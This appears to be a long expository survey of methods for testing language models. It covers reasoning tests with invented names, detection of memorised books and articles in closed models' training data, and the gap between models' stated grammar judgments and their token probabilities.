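If two facts conflict and neither category they come from contains the other, the answer is "unknown". The program computes the correct answers by following these rules through the hierarchy, so nobody has to label them by hand.

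Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, but a model that always answered "yes" would be right three times out of four in this small problem.

Sadhu and colleagues tested two closed models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI's previous generation. The easy questions used hierarchies with fewer than ten categories, and the hard ones used hierarchies with about 20 to 60. On single chains, GPT-5.1 answered 93.0% of the easy questions and 70.5% of the hard ones correctly. On trees, it scored 96.6% and 80.3%.

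Many of GPT-5.1's errors came from sticking to "yes". After answering "yes" to an inheritance question, it was right 95.8% of the time when the next fact supported that answer, but only 71.2% when the fact counted against it. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 100% and 99.7%. Both did much worse on a second type of problem, about chains of general rules such as "red objects are generally cubic". When a new fact undermined a "yes", GPT-5.1 correctly gave up that answer only 3.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 20.3%. Yet when asked separately how such facts affected the conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognized 95.4% of them as weakening it. Invented names keep a model from recalling facts about penguins, but they don't remove its preference for one answer over another.

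### Real names against invented ones

Sadhu and colleagues also ran seven open models on problems that were identical except for the names. One version used invented words and the other used real things from the same domain, such as "mandolin". On the chains of rules and on single-chain hierarchies, the differences were mostly small and went both ways. On trees, all seven models did better with real names:

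| Model | Invented names | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 65.9 | 90.1 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 74.7 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.5 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 79.3 | 81.4 |

Sadhu and colleagues play this down and conclude that unfamiliar names don't distort their results. The table casts doubt on that conclusion. The average gain is 11 points, over 1,072 questions per version. If names made no difference, seven models would all move in the same direction about one time in 64. That estimate assumes the models are independent, which they aren't, because they answered the same questions.

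The gain has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Models may use prior knowledge about mandolins, in which case invented names remove that help, as intended. Or several unfamiliar names, each split into several pieces, may be harder for models to keep apart in a large tree. In that case, a low score with invented names partly measures a difficulty unrelated to inheritance. The comparison did not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini.

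### What models read into an invented word

People find meaning in words they have never seen. About 95% match "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one, as *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) recounts, and the effect holds across many languages and writing systems.

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025), in *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do something similar with text. They told GPT-4 about a fictional South American tribe whose words sound like what they mean, and had it invent words for 68 meanings, once with prompts in Czech and once with prompts in German. For example, GPT-4 invented "looana" for "movement".

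Guessers then saw two real words and two invented ones and had to match each invented word to a real one. With two possible pairings, chance is 50%. The 672 Czech and German speakers were right 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group and the word list. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 75% and 82% on all 2,278 possible pairs from each list. Claude did about as well as GPT-4, which had invented the words, so they don't seem to have contained a code that only GPT-4 could read.

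Word length was the best predictor of a model's success, since long invented words tended to go with long real words. Similarity of sound helped too. Both models often paired the first real word with the first invented one, whatever the words were.

GPT-4 had designed these words to suggest their meanings, so the high scores show that models can use such cues when present. Ordinary placeholders may contain fewer cues, but real foreign words also contained some. In an earlier experiment of the same design, Czech speakers paired Turkish words correctly 57.3% of the time and Hindi words 60.9%.

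Chen and colleagues (October 2026) found much less. They used Italian invented words from a standard generator and gave five models two tests. Each test had 50 items and was also taken by 60 native speakers for comparison. In the first test, the model was given a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the second, it was given an invented word and chose between two real ones. There is no correct answer, so the score is how often the model's majority choice over three runs matched the choices of individual people. Chance is again 50%.

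The baseline was fastText, an older and much simpler program. It builds a vector for any string by combining vectors for its overlapping letter sequences, such as "mes", "ese" and "set" in "mesetta". Its answers matched people's 66.3% of the time in the first test and 58.1% in the second.

The language models scored between 48.5% and 58.8% in the first test. Only one of ten combinations of model and prompt was above chance (p = 0.018), and it used Minerva, a small model trained largely on Italian. Ten independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by luck about one time in six. In the second test, the other four models were each above chance with at least one prompt, and GPT-4o scored highest at 59.7%.

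These percentages look low partly because people disagreed among themselves. Chen and colleagues report an average disagreement of 0.867 bits per item, where 1 bit is an even split. An item with that value has a split of about 71 to 29, so even a program that always picked the majority's choice could have agreed with individuals at most about 71% of the time. FastText came close to this limit in the first test, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had used it to select the items.

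The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all three runs for 16% to 60% of items, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. If "mavinchi" had a strong meaning for a model, the model should have answered more consistently.

Differences between the two studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. In both Italian tests, the experimenters matched the two options for length. The match was loose, since "enfi" has four letters and "mavinchi" eight, but it should have weakened the cue that helped the models most with GPT-4's words. The Italian study also measured only human-like associations, so a model could associate "mavinchi" with something no Italian would think of and still score at chance. And most of the models had learned mainly from English, so English-looking names may convey more to them than Italian-looking ones. Experimenters can remove the cues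 with the best evidence behind them by matching placeholders in length and avoiding recognizable pieces.

### Distance from known words

Researchers with access to a model's vectors can measure how close an invented word lies to real ones. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) did this with CharacterBERT, an open model that builds one vector for each word from its letters. They fed it 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random strings and 20,000 pronounceable invented words, and found a direction along which the three groups separate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median real word was at 0.75, the median invented word at 0.50 and the median random string at 0.17.

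A classifier trained on the vectors distinguished real words from random strings it had not seen before with 98.9% accuracy. When it had to sort invented words, such as the familiar-looking "flought", into these two groups, it labeled 12,894 as real and 7,106 as random. Even random strings carried traces of grammar, and those ending in "s" lay closer to real words than most others.

The scale measures how much a string looks like an English word, which is different from having a particular meaning. Models that use tokens may also arrange the three groups differently. But the experiment suggests a trade-off: an invented word that reads naturally in a sentence is also more likely to resemble real words inside the model.

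Wu and colleagues could manage this trade-off on BERT because they chose how far their vectors lay from real words. When an experimenter types "X" or "flurp" into a closed model, the model uses its existing vectors for those tokens. The experimenter can't change them or see whether "flurp" lies nearer to "animal" or to "tool". An open model can give a rough idea, but it has its own vocabulary and vectors. The experimenter can therefore only run indirect checks on the closed model's answers.

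### Checking a placeholder from outside

The simplest check is to swap the names. Swapping "Deraw" and "Atool" throughout the problem above leaves the logic unchanged, so every answer should stay the same. This needs no answer key, because the experimenter only compares the model's answers before and after the swap. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, built a test on this principle. They rewrote logic problems in 20 ways that cannot change the answer, and found six models particularly sensitive to changes in the symbols and in the conclusion.

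*INDUCTION* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a pilot that renamed P, Q, R and S to Foo, Bar, Blorp and Wump in 30 logic problems. GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct answers to 22, and Gemini 3 from 12 to 10. With so few problems, the pilot could have missed a moderate effect. Changes can also cancel out in the totals, so it is better to count how many individual answers changed. Some answers will change even without the renaming, as the Italian study showed, and the experimenter can learn how many only by running the original prompt repeatedly.

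As a second check, the experimenter can repeat the test with letters, random strings and invented words, using several examples of each. If the scores agree, they probably don't depend on any one type of name. If scores are lower only with the invented words, the experimenter should suspect those words before the model's reasoning. If the provider publishes its tokenizer, the experimenter can also check before running the test whether the names split into shared or meaningful pieces.

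The third check is to ask the question without the premises. "Is the Zibber made of titanium?" should then get the answer "unknown". Suppose a model answers "yes" in 20% of runs for Zibber, Kitylu and Deraw alike. That is its default rate of "yes" answers, and it will inflate the score on problems where "yes" is correct. If the model answers "yes" in 60% of runs for Atool, the extra 40 percentage points come from the name. In a forced choice without an "unknown" option, the model has to pick something, so the comparison between names matters more than any single answer.

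A placeholder can pass this third check and still interfere once the premises are present. In *Semantic Deception*, GPT-4o recognized every disguised sum as a sum, and the effect of the words appeared only in its arithmetic.

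## Masked names and the books a model has read

Invented names keep a model from answering from memory, while a cloze question about a novel tests that memory. The experimenter removes a word that is nearly impossible to guess from the rest of the passage and treats a correct answer as a sign that the model has memorized the text. Researchers use such questions to find out which books a closed model was trained on, which is also disputed in several lawsuits against AI companies.

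### The name cloze

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020. Researchers usually detect memorised text by checking how high a probability the model gives each word. OpenAI's interface did not return these probabilities at the time, so the team needed a question the model could answer with a single word.

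They used a program to find passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names of any kind, and drew 100 of these from each book. In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go out after heavy rain to plant yams. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" when the man's name was masked.

The prompt stated that the passage was in the model's training data, whether or not this was true. It then called for the missing name, specified that this was a single-word proper name, and required a guess even if the model was uncertain. Two solved examples showed the answer format. A book's score was the share of its 100 names that the model got right.

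Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, would have scored 0.6%. One of the researchers also tried the task, using only what the passages said, and scored 0%. These are some of the models' scores, in percent:

| Book | Year | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 1865 | 98 | 82 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1997 | 76 | 43 |
| *The Scarlet Letter* | 1850 | 74 | 29 |
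| *Emma* | 1815 | 70 | 10 |
| *1984* | 1949 | 57 | 30 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1954 | 51 | 20 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 2012 | 49 | 16 |

GPT-4 scored far lower on most books. It averaged 24.4% on novels from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers, 2.0% on fiction from outside the US and UK, and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

BERT provided a small check on the method because researchers can inspect its training data. It scored close to zero on almost every book but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Part of its training data was a collection supposedly of free books by unpublished authors, and Chang and colleagues found the novel in a copy of that collection.

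A low score is much weaker evidence about whether a model was trained on a book. The novels from before 1923 are free to download from Project Gutenberg, so it is very unlikely that GPT-4's training data left out most of them. Yet GPT-4 missed about three in four of their masked names. GPT-3.5 got only 10% on *Emma*, although OpenAI surely had access to the text.

### Copies, quotations and fame

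To see why the models scored higher on some books than on others, Chang and colleagues took ten passages from each book and counted exact web matches for a ten-word string from each passage. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, most of them still in copyright. Bing and two public collections of training text gave broadly similar results.

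Many of the matches for copyrighted books came from sites that do not offer the whole book. Goodreads, where readers post favourite quotations, accounted for 234 matches, and the study sites Course Hero and Quizlet for 197 and 181. A model could therefore learn many passages of a novel even if its developer never collected the full text. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both numbers, since a widely read book has more copies and more quotations.

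A model may be able to fill in a masked name without having seen the passage. Someone who knows *Things Fall Apart* only from a plot summary could guess "Okonkwo" from a mention of yams. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, recognising the book is probably enough for a high score, because so many of the missing names will be "Alice".

The models' errors suggest another source of lucky guesses. When they guessed wrong, they gave names typical of books familiar to them about four times as often as names typical of books that were barely familiar. A model that falls back on famous names will guess correctly more often in famous books.

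These distinctions matter less to literary scholars, the study's original audience, who want to know whether they can fairly test a model on a given book. Any kind of familiarity can spoil the test. When GPT-4 was asked to date a 250-word passage, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. An experimenter who tested it only on classics would have greatly overestimated its ability to date prose.

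### Masking any surprising word

The name cloze needs passages with exactly one name, which rules out most news articles and exam questions. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, extended it to any word that is hard to predict. They measured this by surprisal:

I(w) = −log P(w | context)

The probability has to come from a different model, called the reference model. A model that has memorised a passage will assign a high probability to every word in it, so its own probabilities wouldn't identify the hard-to-predict words the experimenter is looking for. Ravichander and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, reasoning that small models memorise less. They kept words with a log probability below −12, or about 1 in 160,000, and masked up to ten per passage, one at a time.

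A second version selected words by rank, keeping those for which BERT gave at least 2,000 other words a higher probability. This can give different results from selecting by probability. If BERT assigns almost all the probability to one word, the second-ranked word has a tiny probability, but a model could still easily guess it. The words selected included "loam", "Silmarils" and, in an insult, "hexagon".

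They counted a passage of fiction as memorised if the target model restored at least two of its masked words. The test set had 8,000 passages, about half from well-known books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. For comparison, they also tried suffix completion, in which the model receives the first 50 words and has to continue. They scored the continuation by its longest sequence of words in common with the original, allowing gaps. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really came from the well-known books, and recall is the share of those books' passages that the method flagged:

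| Method | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix completion | 53.3 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Masked character names | 83.1 | 47.2 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Masked words, by probability | 75.8 | 11.7 | 81.9 | 61.8 |
| Masked words, by rank | 73.5 | 10.5 | 82.6 | 63.9 |

Suffix completion was hardly better than flagging passages at random, which would give a precision of about 50%. Masking surprising words worked nearly as well as masking names on GPT-4, but on GPT-3.5 it missed almost nine passages in ten.

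The precision of 82% depends on the even mix of old and new books. Based on the figures for masked names, the method wrongly flagged about 16% of the passages from 2023. If only one passage in ten had been from a well-known book, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 34%. Repeated names may account for some of the false alarms. The passages were longer than in the name cloze and could contain other names, so if a character's name appeared twice, the unmasked mention could reveal the answer.

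News articles proved harder. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 articles that *The New York Times* had submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and 100 CNN articles from 2023. When they chose words by how surprising they were, they flagged 44 of the *Times* articles on GPT-4, but also 24 of CNN's. Discarding words that small chat models could guess reduced these to 14 and 6, respectively. On GPT-3.5, suffix completion did better than any masking method. The *Times* had based its case on near-exact copies of its articles in GPT-4's output, but by May 2024 prompting the model with the same openings no longer produced them, probably because OpenAI had trained it further or added filters.

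Ravichander and colleagues ran a more controlled test by deliberately contaminating a closed model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions released after the model's original training data ended. The model restored 17.0% of the surprising words masked in the questions before fine-tuning and 89.5% afterwards. With an earlier method, in which ChatGPT chose the words to mask, the figure rose from 38.8% to 88.8%. Masking surprising words therefore mainly reduced the number that the model could guess without having seen the questions. The test shows that the method can detect memorised text, but it doesn't show how often the method will do so after ordinary training, which is much less concentrated than fine-tuning on a small set.

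Tests on Llama-2-70B, an open model, suggest how much researchers lose when they can't see token probabilities. A method using masked words found 8.5% of the passages from well-known books, with a precision of 64.9%. A method that averaged the model's probabilities for the least likely 5% of tokens found 10.0%, with a precision of 99.5%.

### Picking the original from among paraphrases

Recognising a sentence is easier than completing it. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore asked models to pick an original passage from a list that also contained three paraphrases of it written by Claude 2. They asked each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models favour certain positions in a list. Thirty passages from a book thus yield 720 answers, and the book's score is the share in which the model picked the original.

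They applied this to 165 books, some published before 2022 and the others in 2023 or later. On the older books, which they called "suspect", GPT-3.5 picked the original 72.0% of the time and Claude 2.1 73.4%. A modified name cloze gave 31.1% and 38.7% on the same books. This comparison overstates the advantage of the forced choice, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and a blind guess at a name is almost never right. The paper's "accuracy" is how often the model picked the original, not the share of books the method correctly detected.

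A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Claude 2.1's AUC was 0.948, but it fell to 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases. Claude 2.1 may therefore have been recognising its predecessor's style in the original paraphrases and ruling them out. Ten people who took the same test were right only 34% of the time. They did slightly better on the newer books, which suggests that the older originals weren't inherently easier to spot. But some of the ten were not native speakers and may have struggled with older prose.

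Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used the same method on 34 programming and business books from O'Reilly Media. Part of each book is free to read online and the rest is behind a paywall. Recognition of the paywalled part would suggest that OpenAI had obtained text it had no licence to use. (One of the three authors, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.)

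The study split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the paraphrases. For GPT-4o, it compared books published before 2023 with books from 2024. GPT-4o's AUC on paywalled text was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.54, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The interval is wide because the comparison used only 24 books, 19 older and 5 newer. An AUC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs, and every pair includes one of the same five newer books. Two of those five were poor controls because O'Reilly had released draft chapters of both before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. If OpenAI trained on the drafts, the true separation is larger than the study found. Leaving out one of the two, *Building Green Software*, raised the AUC for all text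 from 0.79 to 0.86. Still, the comparison is weak because only three of the newer books are clean controls.

Rosenblat and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was merely reacting to the age of the text:

- GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff date and took the same test. A pure effect of date should have shown up in its answers too, unless it was too weak a model to notice.
- They moved the dividing date to several earlier points. The AUC for single paragraphs was then 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 at the real cutoff. Some later dates gave higher values still, which is how they discovered the draft chapters.
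- They shuffled the labels "before" and "after" among the books 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC of 0.82 or more. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of date, because shuffling destroys both.
- They had two other models, Gemma and Qwen, paraphrase a sample of the paragraphs. The AUC for GPT-4o rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and 0.81, so the result does not depend on Claude's style.

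Together, these checks make a pure date effect less likely. The evidence about the paywall is weaker. GPT-4o separated old books from new ones better on paywalled text than on the free previews, where the AUC was 0.64. But most previews are chapter openings, which have their own style. When Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last free paragraph of each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free text had the higher AUC, 0.80 against 0.74, though the difference was not significant.

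The method also becomes harder to use as models improve. GPT-3.5 picked the original 31% of the time on books published after its training cutoff, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. Stronger models can evidently tell a human author from a paraphrasing program without having seen the book. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that if this rate rises above 96%, there may be no detectable difference between single paragraphs. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o and may already be near that point.

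### How many copies it takes

None of these studies could check its answers against the closed models' training data. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own open models and planting texts in the training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the planted and unplanted texts did not differ systematically in age, style or fame.

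Some of the planted texts came from pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. One sentence from each pair, chosen at random, went into the training data. Wei and colleagues then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions. Guessing would pick the planted version 50% of the time. After as few as four repetitions, the model tended to give the planted wording the higher probability.

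They also tested how well several standard methods could tell planted texts from unplanted ones. The table gives the AUC for the simplest, which uses the average probability of the text's tokens, on a model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data:

| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
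| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

A single copy in the training data left almost no trace, but 64 copies were unmistakable. A failed test is therefore almost no evidence that a book was absent from the training data if it would have appeared there only once and nobody quotes it online.

The number four does not carry over to commercial models. Memorisation was weaker when the same texts were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. But larger models memorised after fewer repetitions. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a small model had forgotten them by the end. Wei and colleagues read the preference directly from probabilities, so a closed model that returns only the letter of its choice would probably need more repetitions before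 the preference showed.

Whether a model appears to remember a text also depends on the test. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the text a measurably higher probability, but it showed the first signs of being able to recite the next 100 tokens only at 16 copies.

When Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often in training data, the passages left nearly equal traces. This suggests that famous novels score highly on the name cloze more because their text occurs many times than because people write about them. But models trained only on reworded versions of a biography could still supply the person's details, so a right answer about a character may come from text that shares no sentence with the novel.

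### From recognition to "this book was in the training data"

An accusation that a company trained on a particular book needs a known risk of being false. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can calculate this risk for a commercial model. ("Membership inference" is the general name for methods that test whether a text was in the training data.) Call the model f, the book x, the test score T, and the range of scores that count as a detection S. The false positive rate is then

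Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

Measuring the test's false positive rate for a book would require training GPT-4o many times without that book and counting how often the test still detected it. Outsiders can't do this even once. They instead measure how often the actual GPT-4o scores highly on other books that it can't have seen. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain book would still recognise its prose among paraphrases, but none would recognise any of the comparison books. The true rate for that book would be 50%, but the measured rate would be zero.

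Choosing comparison texts by date makes this worse. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that one can often tell the two groups apart without consulting the model, by working out whether a text is from before or after 2023. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps may affect their results. Their two groups of books also differed in fame, and quotations from a book published in 2023 can't have been online for long before the cutoff.

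One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues reply that stated cutoffs are not always accurate. Publication dates can mislead too, as with O'Reilly's draft chapters. A developer may also have collected books long before the cutoff, in which case the test would check for recent books that were never in the training data.

Another remedy is to compare the published text with alternatives the author could just as well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still prefer "Harry Potter", because publication spread the name across the web. The same objection applies to the name cloze. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found a related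 weakness in tests on earlier machine-learning models. The tests often flagged examples that were close to the training data but not in it. A lawyer for the accused company could use that to discredit the test in court.

Rosenblat and colleagues defend the forced choice against the objection about dates. The model compares a paragraph only with paraphrases of it, which contain the same names, dates and ideas, so a newer topic gives the model no obvious advantage or disadvantage. This answers the crudest version of the objection well, but it does not deal with quotations. Rosenblat and colleagues concede that excerpts from the books may have reached OpenAI through users' queries or quotations on the web, and Duarte and colleagues concede the same about their bestsellers.

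The other answer is to claim less. Ravichander and colleagues say they look for text a model has memorised, and leave open how closely the text it learned from matched the original. Chang and colleagues call the question of whether the books were in the training data "not answerable". The evidence supports these narrower claims much better. GPT-4's score of 76% on *Harry Potter* leaves little doubt that it had learned a great deal about the book from some source.

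Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is long verbatim output, because a model is very unlikely to produce several sentences of a novel by chance. Duarte and colleagues tried a version of this, giving models 50 tokens of a passage and counting a continuation as correct if it was more than 80% similar to the original. This test found no matches in the recent books and few in the older ones, where GPT-3.5 completed 0.8% of the passages and Claude 2.1 completed 3.6%. The suffix completion test in Ravichander and colleagues' study had many more false alarms because it also counted partial overlap.

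The second is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. Suppose a news site picks one of N possible strings at random. If the model was not trained on the site's text, and nobody copied the string elsewhere, the model is no more likely to rank it highly than any other. The chance that it lands among the first k is at most k/N, so a test that accuses whenever the string ranks in the top 1% has at most a 1% risk of a false accusation. Ranking the strings normally requires token probabilities, though an experimenter could also have a closed model choose among them. The third is a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that the owner builds into the text when generating it with a language model.

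Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the text, so they can't help the author of a novel that is already in print. A canary also has to be memorable enough to leave a trace, and a string that occurs only once in the training data probably won't be.

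## Asking a model about language and reading its probabilities

On Llama-2, a test that read token probabilities flagged memorized passages with far fewer false alarms than one that had the model guess masked words. Linguists studying what a model has learned about grammar have a similar choice. They can compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, or ask it which is better. In 2023, Hu and Levy used both methods with the same models and sentences to see whether the answers can substitute for the probabilities.

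### One pair of sentences, two methods

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single respect that makes one of them ungrammatical. The direct method asks the model nothing. It adds up the log probability of each word given the words before it:

log P(sentence) = Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_{t−1})

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so these words contribute equally and cancel in the difference:

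Δ_direct = [log p(has | Every child) − log p(have | Every child)] + [log p(studied | Every child has) − log p(studied | Every child have)]

The model gets the pair right if Δ_direct is positive.

The other method puts the sentence into a prompt. Hu and Levy wrote three kinds:

- The simple question is "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", followed by the sentence and a request for Yes or No.
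- The instruction begins "You are a helpful writing assistant" and tells the model to say whether the sentence is good.
- The complex question gives the sentence first, asks about it afterwards and ends with "Answer:", so the sentence is further from the place where the model responds.

These versions present one sentence at a time. In a second set, the prompt contains both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and the model has to answer with the number of the better one. Hu and Levy ran these comparisons with the sentences in both orders.

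However, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", as the next token instead of having the model write an answer. This keeps the difference between the two probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

### Six models and four tasks

Three of the models came from Flan-T5, an open family with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. These models had learned to fill gaps in text, so Hu and Levy masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the masked words. The other three were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not return token probabilities for them.

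The first task was to predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". It used 384 simple sentences and 222 openings of news articles. The second was to choose the more likely of two words, such as whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview". The third and fourth were to judge the grammar of sentences, first singly and then in pairs, using 735 minimal pairs from two existing collections. One collection, BLiMP, covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, and most of the later studies also use it.

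The direct method nearly always did best. The smallest Flan-T5 model was one of the exceptions, predicting words best when given the instruction. On grammar, every model that scored above chance did better when given both sentences together than when given them one at a time.

Hu and Levy, in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models’ linguistic generalizations*, the preprint of the study, gave the correlation between each prompt's results and the direct measurement, averaged over the models:

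| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Comparing two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judging one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comparing two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. That share is 62% in the top left corner and about 4% for judging one sentence. Hu and Levy concluded that agreement falls as the task or the prompt moves further from next-word prediction.

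Agreement with the direct measurement is much lower for sentences than for words, but the finer ordering is less convincing. The three prompts hardly differ on the grammar tasks, and comparing two sentences agrees slightly better with the direct measurement than judging one does, although Hu and Levy ranked comparison as the more distant task. Part of the drop from words to sentences may also come from how they calculated agreement. The first row correlates the probability of the right word, which will be high for easy words under any method, while the other rows correlate differences between two options. The averages also seem to include models that answered the grammar questions at about chance, and those answers could hardly agree with any other measure.

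### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

To answer "1" or "2" correctly, a model needs more than grammar. It has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the two sentences, and turn the result into a number. Suppose that it has learned the rule behind a fraction k of the pairs, that it manages the judging task on a fraction t of those, and that it guesses on all the rest. Its accuracy is then

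a = kt + (1 − kt)/2

A score of 70% gives kt = 0.4, which could mean that the model learned only 40% of the rules and judged perfectly, or that it learned 80% and failed at the judging half the time. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned as much grammar as other models and still be unable to answer.

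Hu and Levy therefore conclude that negative results from such prompts are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Other researchers had drawn strong conclusions from such results. Dentella and colleagues had asked GPT-3 about infrequent constructions and concluded that it did not understand even common words. Roni Katzir had used ChatGPT's comparisons of sentences to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

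Katzir also rejects the idea that a model might have learned more than its answers show. He argues that people who misread a sentence can recover if they have more time, but that more time does not help a model, so its errors reflect what it has learned. Hu and Levy reply that a model's sentence probabilities can be right when its answers are wrong, and that examples in the prompt or a written chain of reasoning can correct some errors. Katzir's point about time is weaker now, because current reasoning models do use extra time to recover from errors.

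In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that large models can explain grammatical rules but often fail to apply them when judging sentences. Adding the explanation to the prompt improved the judgments in English, Chinese and Russian. A model that improves after reading its own explanation must have had the rule already. Explanations combined with step-by-step reasoning also narrowed the gap between small and large models from 13.0 to 5.8 percentage points, but this result is harder to interpret because a small model given a large model's explanation may be learning the rule from the prompt.

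### Small models lose more

Psychologists who study children call the extra requirements of a test "task demands". Infants of six to nine months will look toward an object that someone names, months before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would underestimate what they know.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. They used 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Reading a model's probabilities directly generally beat asking it a question, on both word prediction and grammar, and the lead shrank as the models got larger. The statistical evidence is solid for word prediction (p = 0.005) but marginal for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the families, asking about grammar produced scores near chance at every size,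 so there was no improvement to narrow the gap.

Hu and Frank found the same pattern within a single model, OLMo 7B, when they tested it at ten points during its training. Its direct word predictions leveled off early, while its answers to the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" improved more steadily. A researcher who relied on the question would have concluded that the model learned to predict words much later than it did.

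All 13 were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such models are likely to do especially badly on questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and Levy found a gap in instruction-trained models too.

### Whether a model can report its own preferences

If answers are to replace probabilities, it isn't enough for both to be accurate. The answers also have to reflect the probabilities of the particular model that gives them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. For prompts that show both sentences, they calculated the preference for the first sentence as

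Δ_asked = ½ · {[log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)] + [log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]}

Here p₁ is the prompt that lists this sentence first, and p₂ is the one that lists it second. Suppose "1" leads "2" by 3 in the first prompt and by 1 in the second. The preference for the sentence is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The formula removes the remaining lead of 2, which is a bias toward answering "1".

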